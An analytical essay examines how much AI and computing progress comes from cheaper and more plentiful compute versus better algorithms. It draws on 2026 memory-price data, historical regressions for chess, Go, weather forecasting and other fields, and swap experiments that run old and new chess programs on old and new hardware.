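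Subtracting growth in spending from growth in compute gives a larger share. Training costs have risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 0.38 orders of magnitude, and training compute has grown about 0.62 orders of magnitude a year since 2018. The difference of 0.24, nearly 40% of compute growth, includes more than falling chip prices. Developers have also moved to number formats with fewer bits, and Epoch AI found slight signs that chip utilization is rising, by about 1.1-fold a year in a small sample of models. The cost and compute trends also cover somewhat different sets of models. In all of these estimates, though, spending accounts for more than half of the growth in compute.

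Improvements in chips account for a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is still a lot of computing. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 over three years. With the same growth in spending but no improvement in chips, compute would have grown about 40-fold.

The split also treats spending and price as separate causes, which they may not be. Companies decide how much to spend on training partly by what the money will buy. If a company spent $500 million on a run because better chips made it worthwhile, some of the growth in spending is an indirect effect of price, and a quarter is too low an estimate of price's share. The calculation describes how compute grew, but not how much companies would have spent if chips had stopped improving.

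Training compute has grown partly because developers run their chips for longer, but this source of growth may soon run out. Longer runs count as spending, since they use up more of the chips' working life. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argued that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, they would need to add chips faster or get more work out of each one.

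### The price of memory

Processors need memory to hold the numbers they work on. The main working memory in computers is DRAM, and McCallum recorded its price from 1957 on. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that in his data the price fell by about 36% a year after inflation, or tenfold every 5.1 years, which is close to the long-run trend for computing. From 2010 the decline slowed to 15% a year, or tenfold every 14 years. A second dataset, from a market research firm, shows the same slowdown, though it may draw on McCallum's figures.

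TechSpot reported in August 2026 that memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to J.P. Morgan. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that the price per unit of memory was back at its 2007 level. Processor prices have not risen on this scale.

Memory has no single price, and prices in different markets have moved at different times. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that continues McCallum's work, records the lowest listed retail price each month. It uses McCallum's figures up to mid-2024 and Amazon listings after that, so its source changes near the start of the price rise. This hardly matters for a fivefold increase that other markets confirm, but a small change around mid-2024 could come from the switch in sources.

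The spot price, which dealers charge for chips delivered immediately, moved most sharply. In spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall*, an older DDR4 chip cost about $74, up from $3.20 a year earlier. The equivalent chip of the newer DDR5 type cost half as much. Manufacturers were giving up older types to make memory for AI, which was more profitable, so the DDR4 price partly reflects DDR4 going out of production. Spot sales are also a small fraction of total sales.

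Most large buyers pay contract prices, which suppliers renegotiate every quarter. The market researcher TrendForce reported that DRAM contract prices rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and projected another 58% to 63% for the second. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese report that also cites TrendForce, gives about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth. Compounded, these figures imply that contract prices rose about fivefold during 2026. The increases may be getting smaller, since EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts of 5% to 10% for the first quarter of 2027, falling to between zero and 5% by the second half.

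AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of layers of DRAM stacked beside the processor. Its makers sell it under confidential contracts, so all public prices are estimates. TrendForce expects the newest version, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Park (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다* that TrendForce also expects the average HBM price to rise 121% that year. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production capacity, so a shortage of one makes the other scarcer.

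### Rising skill, rising memory prices

AI systems improved quickly throughout this period. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score on that index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training gained only 6 points a year. The index shows no sign of a general stall, but because it mixes many skills, it can't show whether any particular one slowed.

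Skill kept rising while an essential part of the hardware became several times more expensive, but this falls well short of refuting the stopping claim, mainly because AI companies responded by paying more. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) notes that Microsoft's planned $190 billion of capital spending for its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its plans by $10 billion for the same reason. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so expensive memory did not stop the growth of compute.

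Memory was also a smaller share of the price of AI chips than of their component cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of component cost between early 2024 and late 2025. But components are only a fraction of the price, because Nvidia's margin is so large. In 2025, HBM for the four main designers' chips cost about $32 billion, while buyers spent nearly $200 billion on AI chips. If the price of HBM had doubled and the designers had passed on the full increase, chips would have cost about a sixth more. The switch to Blackwell chips improved performance per dollar by much more than that.

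The success of AI also partly drives the price of memory. AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and demand exceeded supply. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that extra orders from North American cloud companies were the main reason DRAM contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. If AI's success made memory expensive, we should expect AI skill and memory prices to rise together, so that pattern doesn't show what would happen to skill if hardware progress failed for some other reason. A better test would be a price rise unrelated to AI, such as one caused by an earthquake or a trade embargo.

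The test is weaker still because the steepest price increases came in 2026, and developers probably trained many of that year's models on hardware they had ordered before then. Long-term agreements also cap the price of nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, which delays the effect of the increases.

The effect could be larger in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by major cloud companies will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, but the amount left after buying memory would fall from $105 to $95. Spending on processors, buildings and everything else would therefore drop about 10%, even though the total budget grew by half. If skill still rose at its old rate, that would be stronger evidence against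 the stopping claim, although companies would still be using bigger budgets to pay for the memory.

Engineers are already looking for ways to use less memory. Park reports that chip designers are considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12, so that the same supply of HBM can go into more processors. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a compression method that it says reduces one of the main uses of memory in running language models by at least a factor of six. Nobody has shown that high prices prompted the research. But if such methods become common because memory is scarce, they would support the idea that expensive hardware leads researchers to develop better methods, which the stopping claim does not allow for.

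## Long performance records compared with computing power

Price records show how much computing a dollar bought. To find out whether skill kept up, researchers also need a long record of skill, preferably with the compute used for each result. Thompson and colleagues assembled such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Weather forecasting and oil exploration both need heavy computing and have clear measures of success, though few people would call them AI.

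### Five fields

The chess record runs from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which played on an IBM mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006, the researchers rated programs by their games against people. After that, people could no longer compete with the best programs, so the ratings come from championships in which programs play each other. Compute here means the number of positions a program examined per second.

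On average, chess ratings rose 37.6 Elo points a year and compute rose 38% a year. In a linear fit of ratings against the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more points, close to the 200 that IBM's Deep Blue team had assumed when planning its hardware. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

A quick check combines the two growth rates:

0.14 orders of magnitude a year × 242 points = 34 points a year

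That is about 90% of the 37.6 points a year that programs gained, which leaves fewer than four for better programming and everything else.

The other fields gave similar results. The last column of the table comes from a second analysis, which compares changes in performance with changes in compute.

| Field | Data points in main analysis | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Gain per tenfold, from changes |
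|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 Elo points |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 Elo points |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21°F less error |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing a time trend | 22 percentage points |

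Data quality varies a lot. For protein folding, the researchers read about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest but could work out the compute for only five programs. For oil, they had meant to study four companies, but two had too little data. Chevron's recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100% from one year to the next, so they were left with only BP's exploratory offshore wells.

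The check also works for weather forecasts. The US weather agency, NOAA, cut the error of its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Over those 45 years, its computing power grew by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. If each order of magnitude cuts the error by 0.33 degrees, compute would account for 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees of improvement.

### Why compute may get too much credit

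These checks would give nearly the same results whatever had caused the improvement. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds only 120 Elo points, and better programming adds 17 points a year on any hardware. With compute growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, ratings then rise by 0.14 × 120 + 17, or about 34 points a year. Someone who compares ratings with compute alone would divide 34 by 0.14 and conclude that a tenfold increase adds about 240 points.

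When both series rise steadily, the general rule is

measured gain per tenfold = true gain per tenfold + (yearly gain from other causes / yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude)

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The high percentages of variation explained don't rule it out, since anything that grew steadily from 1957 to 2019 would explain much of the variation in chess ratings. In the weather data, the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so the effects of compute and time are very hard to separate.

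The usual remedy is to compare changes in compute with changes in performance, which removes any steady improvement from other causes. If compute drives skill, ratings should rise most when compute rises most. Thompson and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix. The estimated effect of compute fell only slightly for Go, but for chess it fell from 242 points to 93, and changes in compute explained just 3% of the changes in chess ratings. In weather forecasting, the effect remained statistically significant for forecasts three days ahead, but not for those four to seven days ahead.

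This test's estimate of 93 is probably too low. Programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, and looking at changes magnifies any errors in the data, which pushes the estimate toward zero. The chess figures are especially noisy. Still, the drop from 242 is large enough that the higher figure now looks doubtful.

The oil analysis used a different remedy, estimating a time trend alongside the effect of compute. According to the fitted line, BP's success rate would have fallen 14 percentage points a year without more computing, because companies drill the easy sites first. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the fit implies that compute raised the success rate by about 228 percentage points over that period, while scarcer oil lowered it by 294. Both are impossible, since a success rate can't change by more than 100 points. When two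 causes both change steadily for twenty years, a regression can fit the data even if its estimates of their effects are far too large, because the errors nearly cancel.

Protein folding allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers also had results from a single program, Rosetta, run with increasing amounts of computation. Their regression table shows a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 6.7 points across different programs. Their text gives 3% to 8%, which does not match the table. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points came from differences between the programs other than computation. Two of the five programs were versions of AlphaFold, which used far more computation than the others but also a new method.

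Measuring chess compute in positions per second adds another source of error. More efficient code examines more positions per second on the same machine, so the measure counts some programming improvements as extra compute. Newer programs may also use more operations to evaluate each position, in which case the measure understates their compute.

### The case for a causal reading

Two trends rising together are weak evidence that one causes the other, so Thompson and colleagues base their causal interpretation on experiments that engineers in each field had already done. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, it can give a forecast two hours of computing instead of one and see whether the result improves. Such tests are part of the case for funding. As further evidence, Thompson and colleagues note that organizations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems when they could have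 let falling prices reduce their spending. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson added that NOAA's forecasts get much better when a bigger computer suddenly increases its computing power.

All this is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show whether a tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points or 120, because a buyer would want the faster machine in either case. The argument from spending is also weaker for chess after 1997, when the hardware got cheaper and programs kept improving.

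The 90% figure can also be defended on the grounds that compute and algorithms were never separate. Thompson told MIT News that forecasters "constantly redesign their algorithms" to use 10 or 100 times more power, rather than just running an old program on a new machine. The paper likewise credits computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to exploit it. On that reading, 90% could be a fair figure for the two combined, but it would not mean that an old program would have gained 90% of the improvement from new hardware alone.

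Research on language models has also found that algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured gains in algorithmic efficiency may result from growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing.

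Developers also choose how much compute to use, and they may choose after seeing how good their method is. In 2008 the developers of the Go program MoGo adopted a promising new search method and ran it on supercomputers. In a comparison across programs, some of the improvement from the new method would look like an effect of the extra compute. The comparison could instead understate the effect of compute if a team with a better method decided it could win with less compute.

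Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simulated this problem for language models whose developers choose how much training data to use. He set the true rate of algorithmic progress at 45% a year. The standard analysis estimated 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use more data, and 93% when they tended to use less. The numbers depend on his assumptions, but he argues that the problem affects almost every estimate of algorithmic progress from historical data.

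### The chess jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Its top rating rose smoothly by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. In 2008 it jumped by about four years' worth of ordinary progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

SSDF had moved some programs to new computers, with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken first place from an earlier version of Rybka. Anyone with only the SSDF list could have credited the whole jump to either the new computers or the new program.

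Grace could separate the effects of hardware and software because two other rating lists had not changed their hardware. Both showed a large jump when the new Rybka arrived, so better software was part of the cause. The jump on the SSDF list was roughly 120 points larger, which was also the average gain of programs on that list when its hardware changed.

The 120-point gain provides a rough test of the estimate of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Doubling the speed and quadrupling the cores makes a machine at least eight times as powerful on paper, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, so the average program should have gained about 218 points. The actual gain implies only 133 points per tenfold increase, or 100 without the roughly 30 points that Grace attributed to the 64-bit system. This is a low estimate because chess programs can't divide their work perfectly among four cores,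 but it is close to the 93 that Thompson and colleagues got from changes.

### Subtracting the hardware

In her survey, Grace took the total improvement in a field, subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware, and credited the rest to algorithms. She found that algorithmic gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that most of these estimates took a lot of judgment, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her result "with low confidence".

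Grace thought hardware might account for about half of the progress in chess, far less than the 90% implied by Thompson and colleagues' regression. The estimates differ mostly because of their methods. The regression attributes to compute any improvement that arrived steadily while compute was growing. Grace instead looked for evidence of how much faster hardware improves an unchanged program, such as early experiments with the program Belle, and attributed the remaining progress to algorithms.

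Grace also found an older version of the same mistake. The chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra level of search that hardware made possible, and they took this to confirm that a level was worth 200 points. Grace objected that their conclusion would require software to have made almost no progress in those eleven years.

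Her method can overstate how much algorithms contributed. If she assumes that hardware improved at the rate of Moore's law, but developers also bought bigger machines, she attributes the gains from the extra spending to algorithms. The same happens with gains from more training data.

In Go, programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and she again credited hardware with about half of that. Here the evidence from unchanged programs is more favorable to Thompson and colleagues' historical figure of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. In the middle of the range, a sixfold speedup added about 260 points, or some 330 per tenfold. The gains shrank at higher speeds, and the programs played each other rather than people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the results don't suggest that the historical figure is too high.

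#### Logic, factoring and planning

The cleanest data in the survey come from contests for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The organizers reused some problems from one contest to the next, and the 2007 and 2009 contests ran on identical machines. On the repeated problems, solving time fell 13% a year between those two contests and 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, when the hardware changed slightly. Over the whole period it fell 19% a year, although Grace's summary gives a lower range of 5% to 15%. At 19% a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 11 years. The cost of computing on ordinary processors fell at about the same rate between 2005 and 2015, so algorithms in this field improved about as fast as hardware got cheaper.

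Another list of SAT problems gives a very different impression of progress. One problem on it took 30 minutes to solve in 1994 and about a tenth of a second in 1996. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had chosen the problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving.

The same caution applies to mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. The solver CPLEX roughly doubled in speed every year from 1991 to 2007, in tests that apparently ran every version on the same hardware. But the field became a popular example because it had improved so much. According to related figures for linear programming, which allows fractions, better algorithms produced a 3,300-fold speedup in the years before 2004 and better hardware a 1,600-fold speedup. The algorithms hardly improved from 2004 to 2011.

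In physics, faster computers sped up certain simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up another ten-millionfold, according to a report making the case for large-scale simulation. Grace suspected that the report's examples were chosen to show progress.

Factoring, or splitting a large number into primes, shows how hard it can be to subtract hardware's contribution from overall progress. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, growing by 5.5 digits a year over the last two decades of that period. Over those two decades, the computing time used to set the records, adjusted for processor speed, grew about ten-thousandfold. Larger numbers are much harder to factor, and the record attempts had no time limit, so Grace couldn't say how much of the progress came from hardware.

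She recommended trusting contest results more than retrospective accounts, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after performance on them had improved. She also warned that skills which are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about, partly because researchers try to raise the measured scores. A speech recognition program can get much better on a standard recording without working well in many more of the places where people want to use it.

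#### Did chess speed up when prices fell faster?

Chess ratings also allow a crude test of the claim that skill keeps pace with the falling price of computing. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, Nordhaus's price figures imply that a program on a fixed budget should have gained at most 28 points a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 62 a year from 1980 to 2001.

The actual increase was much steadier. L. Stephen Coles calculated that ratings rose about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994, and on the SSDF list they rose 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The rate may have increased a little, but it didn't double.

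The test is crude because the early programs often ran on borrowed supercomputers, while SSDF used ordinary machines. The price records also differ on when computing prices fell more slowly. Still, the steady improvement in chess is some evidence against the idea that prices directly set the pace. Changes in budgets or programming must have made up for much of the slowdown in price declines.

### Images, speech, translation and language

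In January 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin collected performance records for several AI skills to see what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had changed. She found that exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear growth in Elo in chess and Go, though perhaps less in Go. She attributed the 2008 jump in chess to hardware, overlooking the new version of Rybka, which is easy to miss on the SSDF list. Atari scores relative to a human tester seemed to rise exponentially, which she thought might also correspond to linear growth in Elo.

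#### Image recognition

Constantin at first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, because accuracy on ImageNet, a large test in which programs label photographs, had jumped in 2012 and then leveled off. She later added a correction to the post, noting that on a logarithmic scale of error, the improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear apart from the 2012 jump.

In a follow-up, *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), she plotted six more image tests in the same way. Most kept improving, with the possible exception of MNIST, a test of handwritten digits. Progress on MNIST did slow. The best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% five years later, then took about another 15 years to reach 0.21%.

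She concluded from the corrected curve that returns to computing power were holding steady. But she had plotted error against time and assumed that computing power followed Moore's law. Developers were also buying more processors and collecting more images in those years, so the graph can't show how much each factor contributed.

The 2012 jump illustrates the difficulty. In an email that Grace quotes, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun said the winners had reached 15% error, when everyone else was at 25%, by using an old method of his with a few tricks. He credited an extremely efficient program for GPUs, a large dataset and eight months of trying things out. Yearly error rates don't show how much each of the three contributed, though later researchers have estimated how much compute the winning network and its successors needed.

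#### Speech recognition

Constantin wrote that speech recognition was still far from human accuracy, citing Microsoft's 6.3% word error rate on recorded phone calls as the best result. Microsoft had already improved on that rate. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), published three months before her post, reported that professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and family. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11%, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

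IBM researchers disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They measured human transcribers' accuracy again and concluded that machines had not yet matched it on calls between strangers and were far from it on calls between friends and family. The human benchmark also varies with how carefully people transcribe. Microsoft's paper cites earlier work on a different set of recordings, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%.

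Either way, "far away" was too pessimistic for phone calls, and an earlier forecast was even less accurate. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the top system now has an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

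The gains are uneven, which is consistent with Grace's warning about easy measures. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems, two of which had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English. On whispered English, one system's error rate rose to 34.7% and the other's to only 8.8%. Several systems got more than 85% of words wrong in Urdu.

These records also don't show that compute caused the improvement. Grace cites two studies of news transcription in which multiplying the training data by a fixed factor cut the error rate by about the same number of percentage points each time. Training data grew along with hardware, so a regression of speech accuracy on compute alone would have the same flaw as the chess regression.

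#### Translation

Constantin found no clear improvement in machine translation as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Top scores for Chinese to English rose from 0.30 in 2008 to 0.32 in 2012, while scores for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 to 0.40. The older programs still existed in 2012, so a fall that large is hard to believe, and the scores from the two years were probably not comparable. Constantin did doubt BLEU itself, because human judges had rated Google's new neural system 60% to 87% better than its predecessor while its BLEU scores looked ordinary.

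Human judges turned out to be a better guide to translation quality than scores that reward similarity to a human reference translation. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at yearly contests in which experts mark every error in translations by machines and people. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and its best rank was second. Between 19% and 87% of the segments in the human translations contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Once machines translate better than the human reference, a better translation can get a lower similarity score.

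#### Other language tasks

She was most mistaken about language. Programs had improved steadily at word analogies, answering questions and recognizing paraphrases, but deep learning had not sped up progress on any of these tasks. She speculated that deep learning suited images and sound better than symbols, and that tasks involving concepts and principles might be beyond the algorithms of the time.

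Within a few years, deep learning dominated those tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems succeed about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, and the length of tasks they can complete has been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress since 2023 has sped up on three of four broad measures, apparently because of models trained to reason at length.

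Constantin described the language records accurately, but they ended before developers had put much compute into language, so they could not show what would happen when developers did. The later gains also came with new methods and far more text, so they don't show that compute alone would have been enough.

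## Experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines

Historical records mostly show old programs on old machines and new programs on new machines, so improvements in methods and hardware appear together. A swap experiment adds the other two combinations by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | The starting point | What faster hardware adds to an unchanged program |
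| New program | What better methods add without faster hardware | The current state of the art |

Only the machine changes along each row, so each row gives an estimate of how much hardware contributed. If the two estimates match, progress divides into a part due to machines and a part due to programs, but otherwise the split depends on which row the researcher uses.

### Belle

The earliest chess experiments used only one program and varied the amount of computation. Ken Thompson (not the Neil Thompson behind the chess regression) and Joe Condon built the chess computer Belle at Bell Laboratories. By 1980 its special circuits could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

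In 1982 Ken Thompson made Belle play against copies of itself that looked one half-move further ahead. The copy that looked four half-moves ahead scored 16 points out of 20 against the copy that looked three ahead, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 points per half-move in that experiment and 217 in a larger one a year later.

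A tenfold increase in compute lets a program of this type search about 1.3 half-moves deeper, which would have raised Belle's rating by roughly 280 to 320 points. That is more than the 242 points in the historical regression, but Belle gained less per half-move once its rating passed about 2,000.

These matches had too few games to show how fast the gains were shrinking. By the standard formula that Heinz uses, a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true winning rate from 62% to 98%, or a rating lead of about 90 to 640 points. He concluded that none of the published self-play experiments had enough games to measure a difference in strength reliably.

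Heinz had versions of Fritz 6, one of the strongest chess programs of 2000, play 17,150 games against each other, looking 5 to 12 half-moves ahead. As depth increased, the version that looked further won less often and drew more often, while its losses stayed about the same. The results showed with 95% confidence that looking further ahead brings diminishing returns.

More recent tests show how large the effect is. *Experiments*, a page on the chess programming site rebel13.nl, reports that doubling Stockfish 9's thinking time added 109 points when each side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 points when each side had 20 minutes. At those rates, a tenfold increase in thinking time would add about 360 points in the faster games and 150 in the slower ones. Draws rose from 55% of the faster games to 67% of the slower ones, which left fewer games for the stronger side to win.

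### A modern program on a 1990s computer

In 2019 hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested a new program on simulated old hardware. The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and hippke simulated slower machines by limiting the number of positions it could examine. It played thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs, and hippke used the results to rate it at each speed. The work was published in August 2020 as *Measuring hardware overhang*.

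Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at modern speed and about 3,000 with the computing power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It still matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 when limited to 68 MIPS, a speed available on a home computer in 1994. Moravec had estimated Deep Blue's speed at about 3 million MIPS, some 44,000 times as much. Deep Blue is an extreme comparison because it relied on raw speed. Compared with the PC programs of the time, Stockfish's advantage was equivalent to having roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

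The advantage shrank on the even slower PCs of the late 1980s. A program that can examine very few positions plays badly however well it is written.

These figures are estimates, because hippke did not use actual old computers. Converting positions per second into MIPS and then into calendar years could introduce an error of up to 50%, which is small compared with a factor of a hundred. The memory setting is a bigger worry, because Stockfish kept the same amount of memory at every speed and the oldest machines may not have had that much.

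### An old program on a modern computer

Running an old program on a new machine was harder. In 2021 hippke chose Rebel 6, a commercial program from the 1990s with a rating of 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. Rebel lost 1,000 games in a row in an overnight match against a modern Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much.

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, then reported a longer match on a rented server. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind. Stockfish had a rating of 3,630 at that speed, so

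Rebel on the modern machine = 3,630 − 941 = 2,689

gain from hardware = 2,689 − 2,415 = 274

Stockfish on a modern PC was rated 1,215 points above Rebel on its Pentium. Faster hardware closed 274 points of that gap, or 23%, and hippke credited the other 77% to better algorithms. The statistical margin of 63 points either way puts the hardware share between 17% and 28%. The two starting ratings also seem to come from different lists, whose scales may not match. With about 200 times its original compute, Rebel gained only about 120 points per tenfold increase.

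A second test covered a shorter period, from 2013 to 2021, when the speed of Stockfish on a good home processor rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Stockfish 3, from 2013, gained 189 points when given eight times the compute. On a rating list that compares many programs, Stockfish 3 was originally 379 points behind Stockfish 13, so the extra compute closed half the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of the program against each other and tend to exaggerate differences, the gap was 631 points, and the extra compute closed 30% of it. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to play level with Stockfish 13.

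The estimate of 30% to 50% is probably too high as a share of total progress. The rating list's testers run programs on a standard machine, although they have changed that machine over the years. If they rated both versions at the same speed, the 379-point difference comes from the programs alone, and the 189 points from hardware must be added to it. Total progress would then be 568 points, a third of it from hardware.

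The results are also hard to reconcile. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling up to eight times the compute. To close the remaining 190-point gap at 32 times the compute, it would have had to gain 95 points per further doubling, but chess programs usually gain less from each successive doubling. All the games were fast, and the figure of 32 times for parity came from direct matches, while the gap came from a rating list.

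### Why no single percentage is right

According to hippke, compute explained about 50% of the performance gap over 10 years and about 22% over 25 years, because each further doubling of speed adds less to an old program.

The order in which the program and the machine change matters just as much. Combining hippke's experiments gives a rough version of the full design for chess, using a rating of 2,900 for Stockfish, which lies between its results on 1994 and 1997 machines.

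| | Mid-1990s PC | Modern PC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,900 | 3,630 |

If the machine changes first, it adds 274 points and the new program then adds 941, so compute accounts for 23% of the gain. If the program changes first, it adds about 485 points and the new machine then adds 730, so compute accounts for 60%. Both calculations start with the old program on the old machine and end with the new program on the new machine.

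The 60% is probably too high, because the old-machine result comes from Stockfish 8 and the modern one from Stockfish 13, which is about 230 points stronger at modern speeds. If Stockfish 13 kept that whole lead on a slow machine, compute's share would be 41%.

Even then, changing only the machine and changing only the program would together account for less than the full gap. The remaining 230 to 460 points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine. The data give no basis for dividing these points between the two causes, so an equal split would be a convention rather than a measurement.

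Hardware's share of the improvement also depends on the unit of measurement. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel running at modern speed while examining 20,000 positions a move, compared with Rebel's 16 million, so better methods contributed a factor of 800. Faster hardware contributed a factor of 200. Hardware therefore accounts for 44% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale of compute, but 23% in Elo points.

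### Were newer programs built for bigger machines?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for these tests in a 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Chess programmers in 2020 wrote for machines that examine millions of positions a second, and some of their improvements might have been useless on 1995 computers.

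Christiano proposed two matches to measure this. For the old level of play, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. For the modern level, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. In his made-up example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, a hundredfold advantage, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware. The hundredfold improvement would have helped people at the time, and the rest of the 10,000-fold advantage comes from adapting to bigger machines.

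Christiano estimated from hippke's graphs that 20 years of better software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that win by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important at the 1995 level of play. Software looks more important at a modern level, because the old program can hardly reach it with any practical amount of compute.

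Skill could keep rising even if computing stopped getting cheaper, because programmers could still develop software that improves play on any machine. Gains from adapting programs to ever larger machines would eventually run out, though. The chess results suggest that both kinds of gain are substantial, but they don't show exactly how much each contributes.

A new program on an old machine also benefits from the computing used to develop it. From about 2011, according to rebel13.nl, chess programmers began testing changes with 10,000 to 20,000 very fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1990s computers. Stockfish includes the results of such tests, so when it runs on a simulated 1994 PC, the experiment counts them as better software. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb that required more computing than developers of the old programs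 could have obtained, or at least to measure their effect.

The problem is much larger with learned programs. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no lookahead. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. But training KataGo's neural network would have been implausible on 20-year-old hardware. A fair swap for such a system has to repeat the training with old methods as well as run the finished program.

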